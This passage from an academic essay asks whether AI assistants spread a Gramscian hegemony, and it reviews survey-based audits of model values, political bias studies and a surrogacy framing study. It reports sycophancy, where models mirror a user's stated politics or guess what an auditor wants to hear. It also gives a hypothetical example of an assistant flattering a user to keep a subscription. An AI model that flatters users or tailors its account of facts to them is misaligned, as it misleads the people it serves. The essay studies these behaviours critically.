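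Gramsci's defenders can answer that he expected this mixture of beliefs, since he described common sense as composite. Sau cites the same three sociologists for the point that Gramsci's concepts give little support to the idea that ideology is the main means of winning consent. But if both agreement and disagreement are compatible with hegemony, the theory predicts nothing, so anyone applying it to AI assistants has to say in advance how much dissent would refute it.

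The sociologists' account of the landowners suggests that assistants might instead mainly unify the people who already run things. If managers, civil servants and journalists draft their work with the same few products, they may come to share a way of framing problems, while most other people use assistants for recipes and homework. That would be a narrower hegemony than the argument claims, but it would still matter, since the Moderates led Italy with little support beyond the educated classes.

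The political scientist James Scott thought scholars mistook politeness for belief. At the end of the 1970s he spent nearly two years in a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters had taken much of the poor villagers' work. The poor were mostly polite to the rich farmers who hired the machines, but among themselves they called the farmers stingy, and some pilfered rice or deliberately worked slowly. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what people say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say out of their hearing the hidden transcript. Historians who have only the public transcript will see consent even where people privately object.

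Scott divided theories of false consciousness into a thick version, in which subordinates believe in the values that justify their subordination, and a thin version, in which they merely think the order is inevitable. He considered the thick version untenable. He found the thin version plausible but still wrong, because people who had known no other society had readily imagined their own turned upside down, with the lord waiting at the servant's table. He allowed exceptions only in the rare cases where many subordinates could expect to hold power themselves one day, or where their superiors had isolated them from one another and watched them closely.

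James Scott's theory does not fit AI assistants neatly. The Malaysian villagers he studied hid their opinions because they depended on the rich for work and charity, but someone using an assistant at home risks nothing by telling it that its advice is pompous. Her agreement is therefore somewhat better evidence of belief than a villager's. But she is also more isolated than the villagers, who could complain together because they had all seen the same harvester. A thousand users may receive nearly the same advice about their mothers in one afternoon, and none of them will know it unless they compare answers, so dissent would be hard to organise.

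### Benefits and habits

A simpler explanation of consent is that people get something in return. In *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that workers can reasonably accept private profit, without being deceived, as long as employers invest enough of it and wages later rise as a result. If wages stop rising, workers withdraw their consent, regardless of what newspapers print. Gramsci had conceded part of this when he wrote that a leading group must make sacrifices for those it leads. But Anderson thought material gain was a weak foundation for consent, because prosperity raises expectations that no economy can always meet, and because belief in parliamentary self-government had proved far more stable than satisfaction with living standards.

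An AI assistant has obvious benefits, such as drafting a letter in a minute or explaining a tax form at midnight. On Przeworski's account, people would drop it as soon as something better came along, and their loyalty to the product is probably no deeper than that. But people who use an assistant to save time also get the values built into its defaults. Switching to a rival changes those values only if its defaults differ.

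Using a convenient tool does not in itself show consent to its values. Accepting the terms of service is no better evidence, because, as Losh (2023) points out in *Generative AI, Large Language Models, and the Theater of Consent*, most digital services require acceptance before anyone can use them. Consent to the values begins when a person treats the value-laden part of an answer as settled. If the daughter with the ageing mother reads the assistant's list, ignores its order and rings her brother to ask whether their mother could live with him, she has used the tool but rejected its priorities. If she works down the list from the top because that seems the obvious way to think about the problem, she has, without being asked, consented to those priorities in Gramsci's sense.

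Writers on "post-hegemony" deny that belief matters even this much. Sau summarizes its main theorist, Jon Beasley-Murray, who holds that ideology is in decline and that habit keeps societies stable. People no longer trust politicians or expect much from voting, yet they go on working, shopping and paying their taxes. Beasley-Murray builds on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who compared social life to a game whose players have absorbed the rules so thoroughly that they never question them. Their feel for the game is bodily and guides them without their having to form an opinion about it.

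Sau accepts much of this. He says that none of us agreed to live under capitalism, and that it seems natural because we have known it since birth. But a crisis breaks habits and makes people want explanations, so he thinks ideology deserves even closer attention in bad times. Other critics of post-hegemony object that it refutes a theory Gramsci never held, since he wrote at length about how factories and schools drill people into routines.

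Habit explains well why someone opens the same assistant every morning and presses a key to accept whatever it proposes, but it can't explain why the proposed sentence favours one value over another. Habit and belief are also not clearly competing explanations here, because the habit consists of reading and sending words. A man who has sent four hundred letters in a tone of cheerful compromise has often practised one way of seeing disputes, and Gramsci thought repetition was the best means of forming a popular outlook.

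### Two questions about influence

People influence one another in many ways that don't involve hegemony. Most of these can be told apart by whether the person notices the influence and whether she would endorse it once told about it.

| Form of influence | Does she notice? | Would she endorse it once told? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Yes | No | Her manager threatens to dismiss anyone who rewrites the assistant's letters |
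| Manipulation | Usually not | No | The assistant flatters her so that she will renew her subscription |
| Rational persuasion | Yes | Yes | It gives reasons, and she checks them |
| Default-setting | Often not | Depends on the default | It lists home help before residential care |
| Hegemony | Rarely | Usually | She takes its priorities for plain good sense |

The entries are typical answers, and there are exceptions. A guilt trip is manipulation even when its target sees exactly what is going on.

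Setting a default is an everyday way to get people to accept something without forcing or persuading them. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used "nudge" for any arrangement of choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or much altering the cost. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is one example, and setting a default is another. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86 per cent among the new staff, against 49 per cent among slightly earlier recruits, who had to sign up. Many of those enrolled also kept the low contribution rate and cautious fund that the company had picked, a combination few earlier recruits had chosen. Madrian and Shea suspected that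 some employees took the default as advice.

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that leave people better off by their own judgment, and they ask officials to use only those they would be willing to defend in public. Their standard is close to the second question. But a good default and a successful hegemony can produce the same answers to both questions, since either may go unnoticed and later win approval. They differ in where the approval comes from. A new employee who learns that the company enrolled her may be glad because she doesn't want to be poor at seventy, a concern she had before she joined. If the daughter learns that her assistant puts independence first, she may reply that of course it does, because independence comes first. But if she learned that standard partly from years of the assistant's answers, her approval is partly a product of the influence being judged. Her answer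 to the second question is therefore informative only if she has some real familiarity with another way of ranking the same goods. This is a version of Lukes's demand for a comparison.

### Four hard cases

A man writes to his neighbour about a barking dog and, to save time, accepts a closing sentence from his assistant saying that he would love to find a solution that works for everyone. He actually wants the dog indoors by ten. He has noticed the sentence but perhaps not that it turns his complaint into a negotiation, and he probably wouldn't mind if a friend pointed this out. This is default-setting, and he has consented to one sentence. The default would become part of a hegemony only if, after enough such letters, he and his neighbours came to think that decent people never simply complain. Experiments can test whether users notice this kind of slant and whether it stays with them.

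An employee who must use a particular assistant is in a different position. A claims handler whose insurance company requires her to write every letter with an assistant notices the pressure and may dislike it, but she needs the job. Sau argues that workers in a firm consent out of economic necessity, and that habit mainly helps them endure what the firm has imposed. He draws on a study of an Amazon warehouse in Italy, where managers held five-minute briefings at which staff were supposed to share "success stories". Some workers called the briefings "dog and pony shows". The claims handler may also joke about the assistant's phrases, and if so, the company controls what she writes but not what she thinks.

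Requiring her to use the tool is not the same as winning her over, but it may lead to that. After two years she might find that she thinks of claimants in the terms the letters use, and defends those terms to a new colleague. Coercion would then have led to consent by exposing her to the terms. This would fit Gramsci's remark about American industry that "hegemony is born in the factory".

Accuracy is a poor test of hegemony, since a person can be wrong without being under hegemony. Suppose a user correctly believes that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because of how glaziers made and fitted them. His assistant tells him that glass flows slowly downwards over the centuries, and he changes his mind. He noticed the influence but not the error, and he would drop the new belief if someone showed him it was false. He has trusted an unreliable source, but his mistake makes no group more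 secure. Now suppose an American office worker rightly believes that she may discuss her pay with colleagues, and an assistant persuades her that the law forbids it. She too would change her mind back if corrected, but until then the error suits her employer. If many assistants made the same mistake and many workers accepted it, the falsehood would help keep employers' position secure, as true beliefs also can.

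In the hardest case, a woman asks her assistant for moral advice about her sister, who phones every night and is hurt if the woman doesn't answer. The assistant suggests that she may need to set a boundary, gives its reasons and mentions some objections. She thinks it over for a week and agrees. She knew she was asking for guidance, and she approves of how she got it. By both questions this is rational persuasion, and the consent premise doesn't cover it because she weighed alternatives.

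Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, gives a reason to doubt this verdict. He draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people interpret their needs in the light of cultural values rather than simply finding their wants inside themselves. Because those values belong to a shared tradition, people have to revise them together, and each side must be able to challenge the other and change its own mind. Monti argues that a chatbot, which he calls a "linguistic machine", can't take part on those terms because, although it converses fluently, it shares no way of life with the user and can't revise the guidelines its developer has imposed.

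Monti takes the idea of strong evaluation from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. People judge their own desires as admirable or contemptible, using distinctions from their community's language. The sister's calls might be described as a breach of a boundary, a claim on family loyalty or a cross to bear, and each description makes a different desire respectable. If the assistant supplied the word "boundary" at the start, the woman may have reflected carefully for a week but almost entirely in terms of boundaries.

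Monti describes the danger as a form of value capture, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when someone with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a ready-made, usually simplified version of them, and that version takes over her reasoning. A walker who buys a step counter, for example, may end up caring about the count. Monti thinks chatbots could capture people's values without simplifying them, because chatbots can adapt their language to each speaker. He adds that the companies and governments behind them could reshape a community's moral vocabulary to serve their own ends without answering to the people who use it.

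Monti's argument is conceptual and doesn't show that anyone's moral vocabulary has changed. He cites research finding that the values in models' answers are erratic and depend on context, and he treats this unpredictability as another way users are subject to arbitrary power. But influence that pushes one woman towards boundaries and the next towards family loyalty would not give them a common outlook, so his argument supports a charge of domination better than one of hegemony. Reciprocity may also be too strict a standard. Novels, sermons and advice columns have always given people words for their desires, though no reader could change a novel or a sermon by arguing with it. The main difference is that an assistant applies the words to a user's own sister, in reply to the user's own account, while the user is deciding what to do.

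The woman could learn something about her own consent by discussing the problem with an aunt or a priest who would never speak of boundaries. If she understands how they describe it and still thinks the assistant was right, the assistant has persuaded her. If she can no longer see how anyone could describe it differently from the assistant, her agreement looks much more like the consent Gramsci described.

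## Common sense: the values in assistants' ordinary answers

The woman with the demanding sister got the word "boundary" from one assistant, in one conversation. Her case is relevant to hegemony only if assistants generally answer that way, and if their answers seem like plain good sense rather than one outlook among several. The common-sense premise includes both claims. Researchers have studied the first extensively, mostly by giving models questionnaires written for people, and the second much less.

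### Placing a model among the world's populations

The usual questionnaire is the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask samples of adults in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals. Its most recent round reached 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map places countries by their average answers to ten of the survey's questions. The questions include happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion and homosexuality can ever be justified. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance and a say in public decisions. The other axis runs from traditional to secular values.

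A researcher places a model on the map by asking it the ten questions, telling it to reply with only a number or a category, and repeating this with differently worded instructions. She standardises each answer by subtracting an average and dividing by the spread, so that a question with a ten-point scale does not outweigh one with a four-point scale. She then combines the answers into two coordinates. Some researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weights that capture most of the variation between countries, while *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) averages the standardised answers for each axis. The model's distance from a population is the straight-line distance between their points.

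In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) use a method that puts the average of 88 countries at about (0.38, −0.01), where the first number measures self-expression and the second secularity. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored (3.66, 0.18), which is 3.28 higher on self-expression and 0.19 higher on secularity. Its distance from that average is therefore √(3.28² + 0.19²), or about 3.29, almost all of it along the self-expression axis. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at (1.28, 0.39), the distance is only 0.98.

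Researchers had found the tilt towards Western answers by 2022, when Rebecca Johnson and her colleagues gave GPT-3 texts in several languages and saw that its output sometimes altered or reversed the values in them. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, calls this the model's "American accent". In 2023, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* reported that ChatGPT, asked in Chinese for ten public holidays, included St Patrick's Day and Halloween. On that study's smaller scale, its answers to values questions in Chinese were 0.43 away from those of Chinese respondents, 0.21 from those of English speakers and 0.02 from its own answers in English. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the cultural map and found them clustered near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

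Nguyen and Ahmad found the same tilt in a more varied group of twelve models, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The ten models they could place were all on the self-expression side. The other two refused too many questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave no answer on whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable, however they asked. But the exact positions mean little, because the French model Mistral-7B moved by 2.41 units when they changed only the tone of the instructions. That is slightly more than the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

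They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. They added the variation due to chance to the variation due to rewording, and divided the sum by the spread among the models' average answers. In 49 of 117 cases, the noise was larger than the differences between models. This is a good reason to distrust rankings of models, but a weaker objection to the common-sense premise, because the ratio also rises when all the models give nearly the same answer, as they would if they shared an outlook.

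### Chinese models and everyday advice

China's government requires models developed there to embed socialist values, so Chinese models help test whether the tilt is specific to American companies' models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They compared which acts each model rated as more acceptable than others with the relative ratings of thousands of Chinese and American respondents. On both surveys, the Chinese and American models all matched the American respondents better. On the World Values Survey questions, a model's country of origin had about a tenth as large an effect as this general skew toward American answers. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it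 was a Chinese national, reduced the skew only a little.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports a similar result from a different survey. Two DeepSeek models and GPT-5 stayed close to American answers regardless of the prompt's language or instructions, although the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could move towards Chinese answers.

Other studies do find national differences. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen matched Chinese values closely, while DeepSeek looked American in its attitude to hierarchy. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), DeepSeek judged dilemmas about institutions more strictly in Mandarin than four Western models did (an average acceptability of 2.36 against 2.84), but was more lenient about dilemmas between individuals. The paper suggests that content moderation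 in the Mandarin training may be the cause, since a general Chinese outlook would not explain both results. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), models described political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and their moral assessments differed by region, company and language. The models seem to agree most about private morals and least about politicians and institutions, where states have more reason to intervene.

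People rarely ask assistants survey questions, so Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested their advice in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* He wrote ten dilemmas, about matters such as an arranged marriage or an eldest child's duty to parents, and ended each with "What should I do?" Posing as users from ten countries, he put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). From each score he subtracted the survey average for the user's country, rescaled to the same range. If advice to an Indian user about a woman's career after marriage scores 3.9, and Indian survey answers on gender roles average 2.08, the gap is 1.82.

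The gap averaged 0.76 in the individualist direction and was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Questions about marriage and women's careers produced the largest gaps. On whether to challenge a manager, however, the models were more deferential than the surveys would predict.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because some of the comparisons are loose. For example, the survey benchmark for arranged marriage is attitudes to divorce. Jeripity Venkata also reports that advice for Japanese users was less individualist than Japanese survey answers, which he attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text. A simpler explanation is that the model gave everybody the same moderately individualist advice, which would fall short of Japan's survey score because that score was the highest of the ten countries.

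### Political quizzes

Political audits work in a similar way. The best-known instrument is the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements that the model has to agree or disagree with. One well-known weakness is that the researcher usually orders the model to pick one option, although in ordinary use it might set out both sides and pick neither. Another is that small changes of wording can change the answer. Johnson found in 2022 that LaMDA, an early Google model, gave conflicting answers depending on whether she asked if family was "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

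Comparing models with actual voters avoids another problem, which is that a test's designers decide where the centre lies. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, took 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. For each question, they measured how much they would have to rearrange a model's answers to match those of Democrats and those of Republicans. All six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 75 to 82 per cent of the time.

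A single left–right score still hides a lot. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural matters than models whose weights anyone can download, and that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A person whose idea of the centre was left of neutral would probably make the opposite mistake and label neutral articles as right-leaning.

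### Values in real conversations

A developer can study a model's values through the answers it has already given people, instead of questioning it. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, started from 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week of February 2025. A model sorted them by whether the answer rested mainly on facts or required real interpretation, and the researchers kept the 308,210 that required interpretation. A model then listed the values in each answer, including those that were only implied. For example, if a user complains that his job does not match his role and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the answer implies the value "personal agency". The researchers grouped the resulting 3,307 labels and tested which ones appeared unusually often in which tasks.

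The most common values were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4). These resemble job requirements and may not amount to an outlook on life. Particular tasks are more revealing. In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" appeared far more often than expected by chance, so the advice about the sister was quite typical, at least for Claude. "Filial piety" also appeared among the thousands of rarer labels.

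Huang and colleagues also provide some of the little evidence on whether assistants present their values as values. Claude tended to state its principles openly when it resisted or redirected what a user wanted, and to leave them implicit when it went along. It resisted in only 5.4 per cent of the conversations, so in most of the rest a user would have had to work out what the answer assumed. The study is limited because a company examined its own product over one week and used Claude to find the values in Claude's answers.

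Anthropic has since repeated the exercise on newer models in *Claude's values across models and languages*. The Decoder reports that the company used 309,815 conversations from May 2026, spread evenly over three models and twenty languages, and found systematic differences between the models and between the languages. Even a single company's defaults therefore vary by model and language.

### How alike different companies' answers are

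In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than seventy models, fifty times each. They converted each answer into an embedding and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. When 25 models each wrote fifty metaphors about time, a large share of the metaphors compared it to a river.

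These figures look less dramatic beside a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two people's answers to the same request would also score higher than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, the level that counted as convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

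Nobody yet knows whether people would produce more varied metaphors than the models did. The river metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. They did get more varied metaphors by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, but most people who want a letter or some advice do not add such instructions, so they get the default. Models that share a metaphor also do not necessarily share values. The study shows how one could measure similarity across companies, but someone still needs to apply the method, with a human comparison, to requests like the one about the ageing mother.

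### Whether users notice a slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers be the judges. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises their experiment, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's Gemini models the most neutral. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford GSB, the university's business school, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the impression, especially among Republicans. (Companies now run even-handedness tests of their own.)

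This experiment supports only half of the common-sense premise, though people often cite it as evidence of ideological power. It shows that the answers carry values, but also that ordinary readers can recognise them, including many who share them. Values that people in both parties can spot are not passing for plain good judgement. The respondents had an advantage over most users, because the researchers asked them to look for slant and showed them two answers side by side. Even so, party politics is probably a poor place to look for Gramsci's common sense. Americans know that gun control is controversial, but far fewer would think to ask whether advice about an elderly parent has a slant.

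### Two assistants on surrogacy

Murru and Selva tried to catch the assumptions that a reader would miss. In November 2024 they questioned ChatGPT and Claude about surrogacy, a subject on which Italians disagree bitterly and which Parliament had just made a "universal crime", punishable even when an Italian commits it abroad. They invented six users, a man and a woman each for the right, the left and no stated politics. In a new conversation for each user, they began by saying that the user was an Italian citizen interested in surrogacy and, for the four with stated politics, which side he or she was on. They then asked why Italy bans the practice when other countries allow it, what positions Italians take, what the assistant itself thought and what the user should do. They read the answers closely for what came first, what was missing and which words described whom.

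Both assistants relied on the same few frames, or ways of selecting and ordering facts that suggest what kind of problem surrogacy is. They began with a legal frame, setting out the ban, the penalties and the rules abroad. They used an ethical and religious frame to present opposing convictions as equally plausible, a socio-economic frame to warn that poor women might be exploited, and a medical frame to raise the psychological effects on children and surrogate mothers. They used a feminist frame, about women's freedom to decide for themselves, only in answers to left-wing women.

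Within these frames, the answers changed with the user. Religion was more prominent in answers to women than to men. ChatGPT told right-wing women that the public was united against surrogacy and the opposition was divided, but told left-wing users that the debate was complex and polarised. The answers also included judgements that no one had asked for. ChatGPT told one woman that countries less influenced by Catholic doctrine tie reproduction less closely to "absolute moral principles", which makes it easier for them to regulate surrogacy as a service. Murru and Selva point out that this answer rests on the assumptions that the United States is more secular than Italy and that being secular is an advantage.

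Murru and Selva call the overall result "stereotyped variety", a phrase from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie. The assistants offer several positions, but each is a stock one. In their answers, the right defends tradition and the left values debate for its own sake. A Catholic socialist, or a conservative who favours surrogacy on libertarian grounds, would find little in either position to help develop their own view. Murru and Selva think stereotyped variety is a greater danger than false information, because people accept familiar material without examining it.

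The study is small, and it shows what such assumptions look like better than it shows how common they are. The researchers ran each conversation once, on models that are now out of date, and they acknowledge that a later run would probably give different results. Some of the differences between men and women may also come from the wording of the questions, because the researchers asked what the assistant would advise a woman to do, but how an Italian man could go about using surrogacy. Still, the two kinds of finding fit together under Gramsci's theory. He thought that each social stratum had its own common sense, and an assistant could help several of these persist while framing them all in the same way.

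### Whether assistants only mirror their users

One objection to all of this evidence is that assistants have no outlook to spread because they tell people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Post-training plausibly encourages it, since the people who rate sample answers tend to prefer agreement. If a conservative gets conservative answers and a progressive gets progressive ones, the assistant can hardly be leading its users.

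Törnberg and Schimmel have the best evidence for this. They repeated 500 of their most partisan questions with the preface "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without the preface, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. With it, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat instead raised it only to between 85 and 93 per cent. On a finer measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

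Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models assumed the anonymous questioner was a progressive. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that an audit partly measures the model's guess about the auditor, but add that the lean without a preface is still real.

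This damages any claim that assistants push one party's line on everybody, but it does less damage to the idea that they have a default. If the models treat a stranger as a liberal academic, anyone who doesn't say who they are gets the answer meant for a liberal academic. The models may do this only when the question looks like a survey, since they often gave the multiple-choice format as their clue. But the Americans who judged the answers for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw responses to more natural prompts and noticed a left lean there too.

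It therefore matters how often people reveal enough about themselves for an assistant to mirror them. Huang and colleagues found no explicit statement of the user's values in 54.9 per cent of the conversations they kept. When Claude supported values that a user had expressed, it repeated the same value in about a fifth of cases. This figure understates how agreeable it was, because in the other cases it might still have offered a closely related value, such as "accountability" in response to "competence". Personalisation could also make it rarer for an assistant to know nothing about its user. Since 2023, OpenAI has let people save instructions about themselves, which ChatGPT applies to every new conversation.

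Mirroring also seems to work much better for some identities than for others. One sentence about party membership reversed the models' political answers, whereas Haslett and colleagues could barely move moral answers towards Chinese ones by changing the language and the stated nationality. In the advice study by Jeripity Venkata, all three models became more collectivist when a user named her country, but a gap remained. Writing the request in the user's language had no consistent effect. Compared with English, it made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. *Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that what models treat as politically neutral also changes with the language of the prompt. The contrast between party and nationality may exist because English text contains many arguments between Republicans and Democrats, which a model can reproduce from either side, but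 far fewer that show how a family in Chengdu would weigh a choice.

An assistant that mirrors a user's politics can give back a stereotype, as the surrogacy study shows. A young woman who mentions that she is on the left, and then reads what people on the left think, gets an answer that suits her but also teaches her what her politics consist of. If she had no settled view on surrogacy before, it is hard to say that the assistant merely followed her. So the objection defeats the claim that assistants share a single set of partisan values, but not the narrower claim that they share a frame for a problem, a handful of stock positions within it, and a fairly persistent preference for individual choice in private life.

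### Knowledge or ideology

Assistants that agree with one another may do so because they are right, as they are about the age of the earth, and a sceptic could extend this point to morals. A model trained on a vast amount of text may have picked up moral knowledge, such as that forced marriage is wrong. On this view, a model that departs from a country's average opinion is no more biased than a doctor who disagrees with folk medicine.

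The survey audits provide a partial answer. Nguyen and Ahmad told the models to answer as a human being, and in many prompts as an "average" or "typical" one. Read as a factual question, such a prompt calls for an answer near the middle of the world's populations, but GPT-4o's answers were more than three units from the average country. Superior knowledge of what people are like cannot explain that distance. This argument is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was within one unit, and it does not settle whether the self-expressive answers are morally better.

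Political questionnaires are more open to the objection because they mix matters of fact with matters of priority. Economists can study whether a carbon tax reduces emissions, but they can't settle alone whether the reduction is worth a higher heating bill. The filter that Huang and colleagues used partly addresses this problem, and human reviewers found it 94 per cent accurate. But it sorts whole conversations, and most useful answers contain both facts and priorities.

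To separate knowledge from common sense, researchers would have to analyse individual answers. They could first list the statements that evidence could settle and have specialists with different politics check them. They would count the statements that all the specialists accepted as knowledge and set them aside. The rest would be choices about what to mention first, what to recommend, what to leave out and which words to use for the people involved. If the same choices recurred across companies and across users who had said nothing about themselves, they would be good candidates for an artificial common sense.

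The researchers could then change who was asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel did, and see which parts of the answer changed. Factual claims should stay the same, but in the surrogacy study ChatGPT described Italian opinion differently to different users. Public opinion doesn't depend on whether a right-wing woman or a left-wing man asks about it, so at least one of those users got a misleading account. Italy's ban on surrogacy, however, was a fact for all six users. A fact-checker would find no error in an answer that opened with the ban, but opening with the law rather than the child or the surrogate mother was still a choice.

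It would be hard to find the right people to check the statements in such a study. If every specialist on the panel assumed that an old woman's independence matters more than her children's duty to take her in, they might mark that as established fact, and the analysis would then exclude this value along with the facts. The panel would need members who had grown up believing that the duty matters more and could defend that view.

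## Leadership: whose values these are and whom they serve

A default value can be widespread without any group ruling through it. Even if every assistant put the old woman's independence before her children's duties, Gramsci would still ask who was leading whom. The leadership premise requires a group that can keep such values in place and whose own position is more secure because of them. Critics have proposed several such groups, but there is much better evidence that they influence assistants' values than that they benefit from doing so.

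### The candidates

An assistant's values most plausibly come from the people who wrote the open web. In C4, a collection of web text, Wikipedia is the second-largest contributor and the *New York Times* the fourth. Nine of the ten largest Wikipedias are in European languages. The tenth is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, but a Swedish user generated most of it with a program, including articles about French towns. Developers' filters for offensive text narrow the sample further by disproportionately removing African American English and posts by queer people.

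The web's writers are poor candidates for leaders because they have no organisation and cannot change an assistant's answers. They more closely resemble the peasantry that Gramsci (1949) described in *The Intellectuals*. He wrote that peasants perform an essential function in production but produce no intellectuals of their own, although other groups recruit many of theirs from peasant families. The web's writers likewise supply raw material that others use to lead.

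The companies that train the models can change the answers, and they resemble the rising class Gramsci described. He wrote that a capitalist has to organise the confidence of investors and customers, and that at least an elite of capitalists must be able to organise society in general or choose deputies who can. *Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) similarly claims that technology companies have gone from providing tools to being "cultural and moral leaders". *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) explains how they can lead in this way. Other firms build their products on a few companies' models, so whoever controls those models' outputs can make its own perspective seem normal in products it did not make.

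But the companies disagree about values. When Musk announced his plans for a chatbot in 2023, he complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. Rivals can still form a ruling group if they share an interest that all their assistants protect, such as light regulation or public trust in AI. Anyone who claims that the companies are the leaders has to show that the assistants' answers protect such an interest.

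Inside the companies, the people who compare sample answers do much of the detailed work. Cai and colleagues cite a description of them as "poorly-paid online gig workers" whom researchers selected for "agreement with researcher judgments". Raters chosen this way pass on the researchers' values and have little room to add their own. Gramsci compared industrial technicians to junior army officers, who carry out a plan they did not help draw up, and the comparison also fits the raters. The staff who write the guidelines have more freedom, and conservatives who complain of progressive bias often have these staff in mind. But their employer can dismiss them, so any leadership they exercise lasts only as long as the company tolerates it or fails to notice it.

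Governments can overrule companies, but the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested gave moral answers closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion, even though their developers have a legal duty to embed socialist values. The US government has also tried to use its purchasing to get the values it wants. The Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department's AI systems "will not be woke". If the government has to specify this when it buys a model, it evidently does not control the model's default values.

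The last candidate is an alliance of all these groups, which would be what Gramsci called a historical bloc. The web's writers supply an outlook, the companies supply capital and decide what to keep, the raters supply labour, and states supply contracts and enforce property rights. A bloc could explain why assistants reflect the tastes of people who do not own them, but it could also explain almost anything else. Musk, for example, could count as a dissatisfied member when Grok contradicts him and as the leader when it agrees with him. To make the idea testable, its defenders have to name the leading group and say what the others get for following. The companies are the most plausible leaders, because only they can both retrain the leading assistants and decide what to sell.

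### Whether an assistant can be an intellectual

Gramsci defined intellectuals by their function in society, so it does not matter here whether a language model really thinks. It explains, organises and persuades for hundreds of millions of people in the middle of their practical work. Gramsci expected the new kind of intellectual to do this, taking part in practical life as a "permanent persuader" instead of relying on eloquence. An AI assistant fits that description better than most newspaper columnists do, because it helps people with practical tasks such as drafting complaints and filling in forms.

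Other parts of Gramsci's theory exclude AI assistants from the role of intellectual. His intellectuals come from particular social strata, take pride in their profession and organise to defend their jobs. A rising class has to win over existing intellectuals because they can refuse to support it. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) argues that alignment leaves a model unable to refuse in this way, since it "cannot distinguish the installed values from its own dispositions". If so, the model would have no earlier loyalty for a rising class to overcome.

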